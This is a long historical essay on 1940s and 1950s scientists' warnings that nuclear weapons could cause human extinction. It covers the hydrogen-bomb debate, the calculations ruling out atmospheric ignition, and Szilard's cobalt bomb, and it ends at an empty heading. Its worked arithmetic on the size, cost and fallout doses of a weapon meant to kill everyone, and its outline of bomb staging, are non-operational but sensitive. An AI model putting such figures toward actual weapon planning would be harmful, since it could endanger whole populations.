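# Scientists' fears of human extinction in the 1950s nuclear arms race

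## Background: the weapons, the scientists and what they claimed

Between 1945 and the early 1960s, a number of physicists, chemists and geneticists, some of whom had helped build the first atomic bombs, warned that nuclear weapons could end the human race. Strictly, extinction means the death of every human being, but many of the warnings concerned something less, such as the death of most people or the collapse of civilisation, and the scientists did not always make the distinction clear. Judging the warnings requires some physics, a rough idea of the size of the arsenals, and a close reading of a few texts from 1949 and 1950, when the hydrogen bomb was still only a proposal.

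### How the weapons work

In fission, a nucleus of uranium or plutonium absorbs a neutron and splits in two, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. The fragments, known as fission products, are radioactive. Above a certain quantity of material, the critical mass, the neutrons multiply and the reaction grows rapidly. Designers have to keep the material below that quantity until firing, which in practice limits the size of a pure fission bomb. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 0.015 megatons (Mt), a megaton being the energy of a million tons of TNT. The largest American fission test, in 1952, yielded half a megaton.

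Fusion instead joins light nuclei. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had directed theoretical work at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, explained the difference to lay readers in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950). A neutron has no electric charge and can enter a uranium nucleus at any speed, whereas two hydrogen nuclei repel each other and must collide very fast to fuse. Such speeds require enormous temperatures, which on Earth only a fission bomb could supply. The fuel is deuterium or tritium, heavy forms of hydrogen that react far more readily than the ordinary kind. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so a designer who can ignite it can add as much as the aircraft or ship will carry.

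In 1949 nobody knew how to ignite the fusion fuel in a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way in 1951, and American designers later replaced the liquid deuterium, which was awkward to use, with a solid compound, lithium deuteride. The three-stage bomb adds a casing of ordinary uranium. Slow neutrons rarely split this metal, but the fast neutrons from fusion do, so fission sets off fusion, which then causes more fission. The last stage often supplied at least half the yield and most of the lasting radioactivity.

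### What one bomb could do, and what it could not

Bethe considered a bomb a thousand times as powerful as Hiroshima's, or about 15 Mt. The radius of severe blast damage grows only as the cube root of the yield, so it would increase from one mile at Hiroshima to ten. The radius of fatal flash burns, which was 4,000 or 5,000 feet at Hiroshima, grows roughly as the square root of the yield. It would increase about thirtyfold, and Bethe put it at 20 miles or more.

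One such bomb could destroy any city in the world, but blast was unlikely to kill everyone. A circle ten miles in radius covers about 314 square miles, and the Earth has some 57 million square miles of land, so levelling all of it would take around 180,000 bombs of 15 Mt. If the United States had put all the explosive energy of its 1960 arsenal into bombs of that size, they would have levelled less than one per cent of the land. The share of people killed would be far higher because people crowd into cities, but extinction would require killing the last survivors too, and they would be in places that nobody had reason to bomb.

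The radioactivity a bomb produces, by contrast, rises in direct proportion to the amount of material that reacts, and wind carries it well beyond the blast. This is the main reason scientists who feared extinction focused more on radiation than on fire and blast.

The modern unit of absorbed dose is the gray (one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue). Writers in the 1950s mostly used the roentgen, and for gamma rays 100 roentgens are roughly equivalent to one gray. A whole-body dose of about 4 gray (estimates run from about 3 to 5), received within a day or so, kills around half of those exposed if they get no medical care. The body repairs part of the damage over time, so a dose from debris that falls within hours is much deadlier than the same dose accumulated over decades. The tolerance dose, the exposure then thought acceptable for workers, was far lower, at a tenth of a roentgen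 a day during the war.

### Events and arsenals

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb, which its early American designers called the Super. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the physicist Herbert York, describes the main tests that followed. The American device Mike yielded 10 megatons in November 1952, and a Soviet bomb tested in August 1953 got part of its much smaller yield from fusion. The American Bravo test reached 15 megatons in March 1954, and the Soviet Union tested its first true superbomb, of a few megatons, in November 1955. In 1963 the two powers and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere,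 under water and in space but allowed them underground.

| Year | US warheads | US total yield (Mt) | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 300 | about 10 | about 5 |
| 1955 | about 2,400 | about 2,900 | about 200 |
| 1960 | about 18,600 | about 20,500 | about 1,600 |

The American figures are rounded from totals that the US Department of Energy has declassified. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, because Moscow has published no comparable series for total yield. The few bombs the Soviet Union had in 1950 were close copies of the Nagasaki design, with a combined yield of roughly a tenth of a megaton.

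Anyone who wrote about extinction in 1950 was writing about weapons that did not yet exist. The entire American stockpile that year held about as much explosive energy as the Mike device alone released in 1952. By 1955, the stockpile held nearly three hundred times as much.

### The people who warned

Scientists from the Chicago branch of the wartime bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and it became the main forum for the debate (its Doomsday Clock dates from 1947). The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Albert Einstein, followed in May 1946. It raised money and lobbied. Its first appeal for funds, quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, warned of catastrophe in general terms. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament, began in 1957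 in response to *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which had called for such a meeting.

Secrecy hampered all of them. In March 1950 the *Bulletin* printed *Fateful Decision*, a short piece in which J. Robert Oppenheimer (1950), the former director of Los Alamos, objected that the government was deciding on the basis of secret facts. He argued that the public needed those facts to debate policy and that they could be of little help to an enemy. On the same page twelve physicists, including Bethe, called the hydrogen bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to pledge never to use it first.

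Oppenheimer knew what lay behind the secrecy, because he had chaired the committee that advised against the Super.

### The advice of October 1949

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked the scientists on its General Advisory Committee whether to develop the Super at high priority. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they unanimously opposed making that effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They also foresaw the third stage in outline, noting that surrounding the deuterium with uranium could easily make the contamination worse.

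Their chief objection was that the bomb was too large for any purpose except killing civilians. They discussed extinction more briefly. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, signed a majority annex in which they said they were "alarmed as to the possible global effects of the radioactivity" from a few very large bombs. They added that reasonable people everywhere would see a weapon of essentially unlimited power as an intolerable "threat to the future of the human race". They made this claim as part of an argument about world opinion, and did not support it with an estimate of the radiation dose or the number of bombs.

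The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion from the majority. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, while Fermi and Rabi wanted it to invite other nations to join a pledge against the weapon. They also used stronger language, writing that because the weapon's destructiveness had no limit, its very existence was "a danger to humanity as a whole", and that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their claim that it had no limit referred to the weapon's design. The committee's main report had said that delivery by aircraft would restrict the bomb to some hundreds of times the power of existing bombs, and that only delivery by ship or submarine would remove this restriction.

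In November, the commissioners passed the question to Truman in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), which listed among its technical premises a possibility that "perhaps ten" Supers would pollute the atmosphere "to a dangerous extent". They said they hoped to have a tentative answer soon, and did not define "dangerous". Three of the five commissioners recommended against development. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and develop the bomb if those failed.

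Strauss (1949) soon put his own case to the president in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He granted that the weapon was one of mass destruction on an unprecedented scale, but pointed out that scientists had described the atomic bomb in similar terms in 1941, and that some of the same advisers had recommended thermonuclear research in June 1945. He had a point about the record. The historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, found that most of the leading figures had changed sides, several of them more than once. Fermi, for example, supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, urged work on it from early 1947 and opposed it again in October 1949. By then, the Soviet test and the proposal for a crash programme had changed the political question. Knowledge of fallout had changed little, which suggests that new findings about radiation did not drive the reversal.

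The public saw none of this. The government kept the advisers' report secret until 1974.

### Einstein's statement of February 1950

The warning the public did hear came from Einstein on 12 February 1950, on the first edition of Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme. His statement, *Arms Can Bring No Security* (Einstein, 1950), mostly argued that seeking safety through armament was folly and that a supranational authority was needed. In one sentence, he said that if the hydrogen bomb project succeeded, radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere and hence "annihilation of any life on earth" would be within the range of technical possibilities. A few lines later he added that at the end of the arms race "there beckons more and more clearly general annihilation".

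*Einstein Opposes the H-Bomb* (Bush, 2013) quotes the next morning's *Washington Post* headline, which said Einstein feared the bomb "might" annihilate any life, so at least one newspaper kept the hedge. Einstein offered no calculation. He had not helped design the bomb, and his authority on this point was that of a famous physicist repeating a worry then common among his colleagues. The worry was serious enough that the commissioners had put a version of it to Truman three months earlier, but they had presented it as an open question.

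Einstein's warning was also a change of mind. Bell (1950), a Trotskyist writer who commented within days of the broadcast, compared it with Einstein's article in the *Atlantic Monthly* of November 1945, in which he had expected an atomic war to kill perhaps two-thirds of humanity and civilisation to recover afterwards. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that the same article called war inevitable for as long as powerful sovereign nations existed.

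### Three claims and one product

A reader can take three separate claims from texts like these:

1. Extinction is technically possible: somebody could build weapons, in sufficient number, that would kill everyone.
2. A large nuclear war would cause it.
3. Such a war is likely.

The second and third are the two factors of a product. Over any given period,

P(extinction through nuclear war) = P(nuclear war) × P(extinction, given nuclear war).

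The last term, the conditional risk, is the chance that a war would cause extinction if it happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of war over some decades is 40 per cent and the conditional risk is 1 per cent. The risk of extinction is then 0.4 per cent. A listener who hears that war is likely and that extinction is possible may confuse the two and put the risk of extinction at 40 per cent, which is a hundred times too high. The first claim is very little help in estimating either factor, because it concerns what could be built. The conditional risk depends on the weapons that governments actually own and how they would use them. For example, a bomb of unlimited power carried in a ship's hold is relevant to the first claim even if no navy ever orders one.

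In an article of April 1950, Bethe called the hydrogen bomb a "weapon of total annihilation", but his description of the aftermath of a war implied that some people would survive. He predicted ruined cities, hunger, the loss of technology and "a new Dark Age". The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further five years later, in a letter to Einstein that the History News Network quotes.

| Statement | Extinction possible? | War would cause it? | War likely? |
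|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, November 1945 | Not raised | No: a third of humanity survives | Yes, "inevitable" among sovereign powers |
| Emergency Committee appeal, 1946 | Not raised | Not raised | Loosely: "we drift toward unparalleled catastrophe" |
| General Advisory Committee majority, October 1949 | Yes, as a fear | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Fermi and Rabi, October 1949 | Yes, in general terms | Not claimed | Not claimed |
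| Dean, November 1949 | Not raised | Not raised | Yes: Soviet aggression "a strong possibility" |
| Einstein, February 1950 | Yes, for all life | Not directly | Hinted at in "beckons" |
| Bethe, April 1950 | Not claimed | No: a Dark Age | Not estimated |
| Russell, February 1955 | Yes | "May well" | Not in the words quoted |

None of these writers plainly asserts all three claims. The advisers closest to the weapon's design made only the first, and the firmest statement in 1949 on the likelihood of war came from Dean, who was prepared to build the bomb. Russell's "may well" comes closest to a claim about the conditional risk, and he made it after the Bravo test, when 15 Mt bombs already existed. Public discussion had gone further before then. In *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*, a radio discussion two weeks after Einstein's broadcast, Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950) debated the size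 and cost of the new weapon, and the physicist Leo Szilard described a bomb that would kill everybody.

The product leaves out one way humanity could go extinct. If a nuclear explosion could set fire to the air or the oceans, a single peacetime test would be enough, whatever the probability of war.

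## Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The feared fire was a fusion reaction spreading through the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Ordinary burning releases roughly one electronvolt (a unit of energy used for single particles) per atom, whereas two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release nearly 18 million. If a bomb heated some of the air enough for its nitrogen to fuse, and the energy released heated the neighbouring air enough to do the same, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Physicists on the wartime bomb project considered this possibility in 1942, and Bethe, at least, thought they had ruled it out well before the first test.

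### Teller's question

Teller raised the question at Berkeley, in a group of about eight physicists. They were discussing whether an atomic bomb could ignite a vessel of deuterium, and he asked whether the nitrogen in the air might ignite too. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled what followed. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was then at a lake in Michigan. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get through their repulsion and react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned.

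Bethe was even more dismissive in a 1982 interview, quoted in Philip Ball's Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He said he had not believed it "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. These are memories forty and fifty years old. Teller was less categorical in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, but that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier. But he was right that the physicists had less to go on then. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

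On the morning of the Trinity test in July 1945, Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. Conant wrote afterwards that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe worried instead that the part he had helped design to set off the chain reaction would fail.

### Two arguments from 1946

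In March 1946, when the US Navy was planning bomb tests at sea, including one under water, Bethe (1946) argued in the *Bulletin* that no existing or planned bomb could make the surrounding air or water hot enough to ignite. A bomb contains a lot of inert material, so the air or water next to it reaches only about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in stars, the most likely reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. If a bomb did heat some water to 20 million degrees, the water would lose at least 10²⁶ times as much energy to radiation as fusion released. Bethe also considered whether an undiscovered resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily, could make up the difference, but even the strongest possible resonance would leave the energy from fusion many powers of ten too small.

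In August, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller took on a harder question in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They supposed that some air was already as hot as one liked, however it had got that way, and asked whether the reaction would keep going. It can do so only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away, so they calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss to radiation ÷ rate of energy production by fusion.

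Above 1, the reaction dies out. Where they lacked data, the three men adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers".

They took the production side first. The nucleus to fear was ordinary nitrogen, because oxygen and argon nuclei are more stable and yield comparatively little. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which carry off 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) between them. How often this happens depends on the cross section, σ, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. If a cubic centimetre of air holds N nitrogen nuclei, and they approach each other at an average speed v, each nucleus accounts for energy at a rate of

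½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV.

The formula includes a factor of one half because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put N at 4 × 10¹⁹ and σ at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Physicists often give very high temperatures in MeV, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature the formula gives roughly 1.3 MeV per nucleus every microsecond.

Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. The X-rays carry this energy away because air is transparent to them. The electrons stay cooler than the nuclei and settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. That temperature determines how fast energy is lost.

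| Assumption in LA-602 | Why it exaggerates the danger |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy to touch | Later measurements found fusion less likely than this |
| Every fusion yields 17.7 MeV | Other outcomes yield less usable energy |
| The products deposit their energy where they form | Alpha particles can travel tens of metres and leave the hot region |

Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" described one "only disquieting feature" of the result: the safety factor fell rapidly as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. If nitrogen had been 60 per cent more reactive than assumed, energy production would have matched this form of loss.

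Two other obstacles made ignition less likely than the margin suggests. The first was the volume of air a bomb would have to heat. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so the heated sphere would need at least that radius, or too much energy would leak out. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, with all the energy going into the air. That is between 25,000 and 30,000 Mt, compared with about 0.02 Mt for the Trinity bomb, and more than the entire American arsenal of 1960. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air.

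The other obstacle appears once the burning region has grown by about 100 metres. Escaping X-rays then start to hit electrons and take more energy from them, which cools the air further. According to the report's abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this would prevent a chain reaction even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

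The report was more guarded at the end. It could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and it added that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" was written thirteen months after Trinity, and it is uncertain how closely it follows the wartime reasoning. Bethe remembered Konopinski working on the problem at Los Alamos. In an oral history on Web of Stories, Teller recalled working there with Konopinski on a question that had first come up at Berkeley, probably atmospheric ignition.

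### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in the *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had come out at more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the passage. Horgan later gave the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

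There is no good evidence that anyone calculated the probability of igniting the atmosphere. LA-602 compares two rates, and converting its ratio of 1.6 into a probability would require an estimate of how likely the inputs were to be wrong, and by how much. LA-602 does not include such an estimate, and Bethe did not make one in 1946. When the story resurfaced in the 1970s, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that Compton had seen neither his calculation nor Konopinski's better one. If that is right, Compton cannot have taken the figure from either calculation.

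The number could still have been Compton's own limit on the risk he would accept. AI Impacts argues that it probably was, since he lived until 1962 and never disputed Buck's account. But silence about an article in a Sunday supplement is weak evidence. Ball also wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. In that memoir, as Wiescher and Langanke summarise it, Compton and Oppenheimer concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that a runaway reaction would not happen, but they set no numerical limit. Bethe knew the physics but could not know what risk Compton had privately been willing to accept. I think it more likely that Compton or Buck put a figure on a wish for near-certainty than that the number was simply invented.

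If Compton meant three in a million as a limit, it was fairly loose. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

### Hydrogen bombs and the sea

Bethe's argument depended on how hot a bomb could make its surroundings, and he had said that any improved design would need a new check. The hydrogen bomb was an obvious candidate for one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had noted that it might threaten the air more than a fission bomb, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb. Sea water was a separate concern, since about one in 6,000 of its hydrogen atoms is deuterium, the fuel of the Super.

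The physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate for his work on high pressures, had already written to Bethe about the underwater test in 1946. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics but doubted anyone had the imagination to foresee what might happen so far beyond existing knowledge. He also feared a public backlash against science if it came out that the case for safety had been flimsy.

LA-602 lacked measurements of how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make these measurements, which came in the 1950s. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed, so the most important guess in the report had erred on the safe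 side.

In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin* and asked for new computer calculations. The Livermore weapons laboratory made them, and its director reported the results to the government in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel 1975). One simulated explosion released 375 Mt in air in a fraction of a microsecond. For collisions energetic enough to bring nitrogen nuclei into contact, the Livermore physicists assumed a cross section five times the geometric size of the nuclei. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. In a simulated sea with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, reactions added 0.006 per cent to the energy of a 500 Mt explosion. The reaction failed to spread even in pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen.

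Livermore also tested chain reactions that the physicist J. R. McNally had proposed, in which the products of one reaction set off the next. These were one version of the "less simple mode of burning" that the 1946 paper had left open. Experiments had shown that the relevant cross sections were more than ten times too small to sustain such a chain.

Batzel pointed out that even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, it would be far too cool to ignite the air next to it once the matter and the radiation had reached the same temperature. That temperature would be below about 17 million degrees, with over 99 per cent of the energy in the radiation. The exact reactivity of nitrogen is therefore much less important.

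Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a fuller analysis in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances". They calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium could ignite, but only with a bomb of 20 million megatons, about a thousand times the total yield of the American arsenal in 1960.

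### Could the calculation itself have been wrong?

Physicists could answer Teller's question because it concerned a specific mechanism, so they knew what to calculate. They needed only an upper limit on the reactivity of nitrogen, which they could get from the size of the nucleus. Others could then repeat the work with different methods and better data, although LA-602 stayed secret until 1973 and weapons laboratories did much of the later checking. The physicist Adrian Kent, who in 2000 criticised similar safety assessments for a particle collider, wanted such debates to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

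None of this removes the possibility of a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined the general problem in 2010, in *Probing the Improbable*. The risk has two parts:

P(ignition) = P(ignition, if the calculation is sound) × P(sound) + P(ignition, if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

If the proof that ignition is impossible is sound, there is no risk, so all the risk comes from the chance that the proof is flawed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calculation has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that ignition has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it does. The total risk is then one in a million, even though the calculation rules ignition out. Weapons physicists did make serious errors. The designers of the Bravo bomb, for example, misjudged a reaction in its lithium and badly underestimated the yield.

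The best protection against an error in the calculations that ruled out ignition is evidence that the same error would not affect. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and have kept them at up to 20 million degrees for billions of years without the rapid burning that scientists feared, although Bethe granted that estimates of the temperatures inside stars also rest on theory. Deuterium fuses far more easily than nitrogen, yet weapon designers found it very hard to ignite even on purpose. Measured cross sections, which show how likely nuclei are to react, are stronger evidence than the Earth's survival of the Trinity test, because nobody would have been left to record it if the atmosphere had ignited.

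In July 1945 the physicists had theory and evidence from the stars, but they lacked later measurements and the experience of the long struggle to ignite deuterium. The case for calling ignition impossible was therefore stronger when Bethe did so in the 1970s than it had been at Trinity. His wording had also become firmer. Soon after the war, Time reported, he told a Senate committee only that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In his 1946 article Bethe acknowledged that some scientists might still see a remote chance of an error in the theory, but he thought they would all agree that an atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger.

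## The cobalt bomb: a weapon designed to kill everyone

The cobalt bomb was a hypothetical weapon whose neutrons would turn ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60, a radioactive form that loses half its activity every 5.3 years. Cobalt-60 lasts long enough for wind to carry it around the world, and too long for most people to wait it out in a shelter. Unlike a fire in the atmosphere, the weapon required no doubtful nuclear reaction beyond those of the hydrogen bomb. Leo Szilard described such a weapon on American radio in February 1950 to warn where the hydrogen bomb might lead.

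### The broadcast of 26 February 1950

The University of Chicago Round Table was an unscripted discussion programme on NBC. Szilard, who in 1939 had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic energy, suggested the topic and appeared with Bethe, the physicist Frederick Seitz and the chemist Harrison Brown. In the opening minutes, printed in the pamphlet edition by Bethe and colleagues, Szilard complained that Truman had announced the hydrogen bomb without explaining what it meant.

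When the talk turned to radioactivity, Bethe raised the danger of carbon-14, which the bomb's neutrons would make from nitrogen in the air. Szilard accepted the point but said it would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs to endanger life. He was thinking of a bomb deliberately rigged to produce a dangerous element with a life of about five years, which would settle slowly over the whole Earth as dust. According to the transcript in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), he had calculated that killing everybody this way would take 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen. He added a footnote to the printed version giving cobalt as an example of a suitable element.

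Szilard then asked who would want to kill everybody on Earth. In answer, he imagined that the United States was about to win a ten-year war against Russia, and that the Russians threatened to detonate their bombs and kill everyone unless the Americans stopped. He did not think the Americans could go on. He concluded that any country with such bombs would be invincible and would not have to deliver them to a target. In a letter a few days later, he argued that countries would be most tempted to rig bombs in this way if hydrogen bombs turned out to be hard to deliver.

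Brown asked whether any nation would kill everyone in the world rather than accept defeat. Szilard said he did not know whether the Americans or the Russians would, but he thought both might threaten to, and that nobody would dare assume they were bluffing. His military argument depends on that last claim, for which he gave no evidence.

On 1 March, David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the broadcast. He had opposed a crash programme for the Super, but he accused the "oracles of annihilation" of spreading hopelessness and giving the Russians ideas. Szilard replied that Lilienthal had called the statements frightening without calling them untrue. He wrote that if a house was on fire, he was against keeping it secret for fear of scaring the occupants.

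### Working through Szilard's sum

Szilard published his starting figures and his result, and the steps between them are short. A cobalt-60 atom has about sixty times the mass of a neutron, so if every neutron turns one atom of ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60, 50 tons of neutrons produce 3,000 tons of cobalt-60. (American tons are about a tenth lighter than metric tonnes, a difference too small to matter here.) In *The Hell Bomb*, the science reporter Laurence (1950) used the same factor of sixty but quoted Szilard as saying 400 tons of heavy hydrogen instead of 500.

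The activity of a radioactive substance, meaning the number of atoms that decay each second, is

activity = number of atoms × 0.693 ÷ half-life.

The half-life of cobalt-60 is about 166 million seconds. The other figures follow from the Earth's surface area, 510 million square kilometres, and from standard tables that convert activity on the ground into a dose one metre above it.

| Step | Result |
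|---|---|
| Atoms of cobalt-60 in 3,000 tonnes | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Total activity | 1.25 × 10²³ decays per second |
| Mass on each square metre, if spread evenly | about 6 micrograms |
| Activity on each square metre | about 240 million decays per second |
| Dose rate outdoors at the start | about 2 milligray an hour, or 0.05 gray a day |
| Dose outdoors in the first year | about 17 gray |
| Dose outdoors until the cobalt has decayed | about 140 gray |

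A dose of 140 gray is about 14,000 roentgens in the older unit. Szilard's footnote gave a total "of the order of 10,000", so his arithmetic was sound. The initial rate of about 5 roentgens a day is fifty times the wartime tolerance dose.

A person who stayed outdoors would receive 4 gray, enough to kill about half of people if received over a short period, in around 80 days. They would reach 10 gray, which Szilard took as the short-term lethal dose, in about seven months. They could survive past both points because radiation is less deadly when the dose builds up slowly. Szilard allowed for this by choosing a total dose ten times his short-term lethal dose, but nobody knew how long people could survive at 0.05 gray a day. It might be a few months or more than a year.

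The sum also assumes that:

- the dust settles evenly over land and sea
- it loses no activity while it is in the air
- it stays on the surface of flat, bare ground
- nobody ever goes indoors

The second assumption makes little difference. If the dust took two years to come down, it would lose about a quarter of its activity. Rain would wash some of the cobalt into the soil, and rough ground would block some of the rays, which might reduce the dose by half or more over several years. Shelter would reduce the dose much more. A metre of packed earth cuts gamma rays of this energy several hundredfold, so someone who lived under that much earth and went outside for an hour a day would receive less than 1 gray in the first year.

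Such a person would probably survive the radiation for some time but would still need food and water, while farm animals were dying and fields were too dangerous to work in for long. Even after 53 years, or ten half-lives, the dose rate outdoors would be about 18 milligray a year, a thousandth of its starting value but still seven or eight times the natural background.

The calculation therefore supports the claim that such a weapon could kill most people without good shelter. Szilard claimed that it would kill everyone, which would be true only if the dust spread evenly enough, and the shelters were poor enough, that nobody escaped.

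### Bacher and Arnold on whether anyone could build it

Robert Bacher (1950), a physicist who had helped design the wartime bomb and been the first scientist on the Atomic Energy Commission, responded to the alarm in a talk in Los Angeles on 27 March. He called the complete explosion of 500 tons of deuterium "one of the real scare stories". It was not impossible as far as anyone could say, but he thought it was "stretching probability a long way". He was not enthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb, which he expected to be little more useful against a large city than ten atomic bombs. But he objected that frightening citizens would not improve their judgement, and he blamed official secrecy as well as the scientists who predicted doom.

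Laurence reckoned that a ton of deuterium would release about 20 Mt, so Szilard's 500 tons would release about 10,000 Mt, a thousand times the total yield of the American stockpile in 1950. By 1960 the stockpile's yield was twice Szilard's total, although much of it would come from fission and the weapons were not cobalt bombs. This growth weakened Bacher's doubt about the scale of the explosion, but his doubt that anyone could predict where the radioactivity would end up has proved much sounder.

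James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, made his own estimate in the autumn of 1950. According to a newspaper report, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, he concluded that a bomb that would come close to killing everyone might cost between $4 billion and $40 billion and take perhaps five or ten years to make. He considered cobalt the only practical element. He saw no "immediate danger" of anyone building the bomb because the burden was so great, but he found it ominous that existing technology could come so close to killing everyone.

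Arnold's cost range looks reasonable. At the price Laurence gave for deuterium, $4,500 a kilogram, Szilard's 500 tons would cost a little over $2 billion. In his footnote, Szilard allowed that most of the fuel might not burn, in which case the bombs might need 10,000 tons. That would cost about $45 billion, not counting the cobalt or the rest of the weapon. Szilard thought a country like the United States could accumulate this amount over ten years without much strain, although he warned that the supply of cobalt might be a limit. In the broadcast he had also predicted that the arms race would push American defence spending, including the dispersal of coastal cities, to $40 billion a year. Arnold's highest estimate was about one year of that spending, so a superpower could have afforded the weapon if it had wanted it badly enough.

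The two men disagreed more about whether anyone would survive. Arnold doubted that such a bomb could eradicate the human race "to the last man", a conclusion that the headline of the newspaper report did not reflect. He expected the explosion to leave some areas relatively uncontaminated, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Science Column*, which was commenting on a *New York Times* article about the debate.

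Uneven settling was a strong objection to Szilard's calculation, because rain brings dust down much faster in some places than in others. In a place that received a tenth of the average dose, someone outdoors would still get about 1.7 gray in the first year and 14 gray in the long run, and many people there might die early. With a hundredth of the average, the first-year dose would be only 0.17 gray, and most people would live. To kill them too, an attacker would have to add cobalt until even the least contaminated inhabited place was deadly. If that place received a hundredth of the average dose, this could take many times the cobalt needed to kill almost everyone else, and killing people in shelters would take even more.

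Arnold showed that Szilard's 500 tons were not clearly enough to kill everyone. He did not prove that extinction was impossible, since an attacker with no limit on cost could keep adding bombs. The *Crimson* was more troubled by the tone of the exchange. It complained that the *Times* had relegated "our collective death to the science column" and treated it as a matter of costs and mechanics.

### Could fallout kill a continent?

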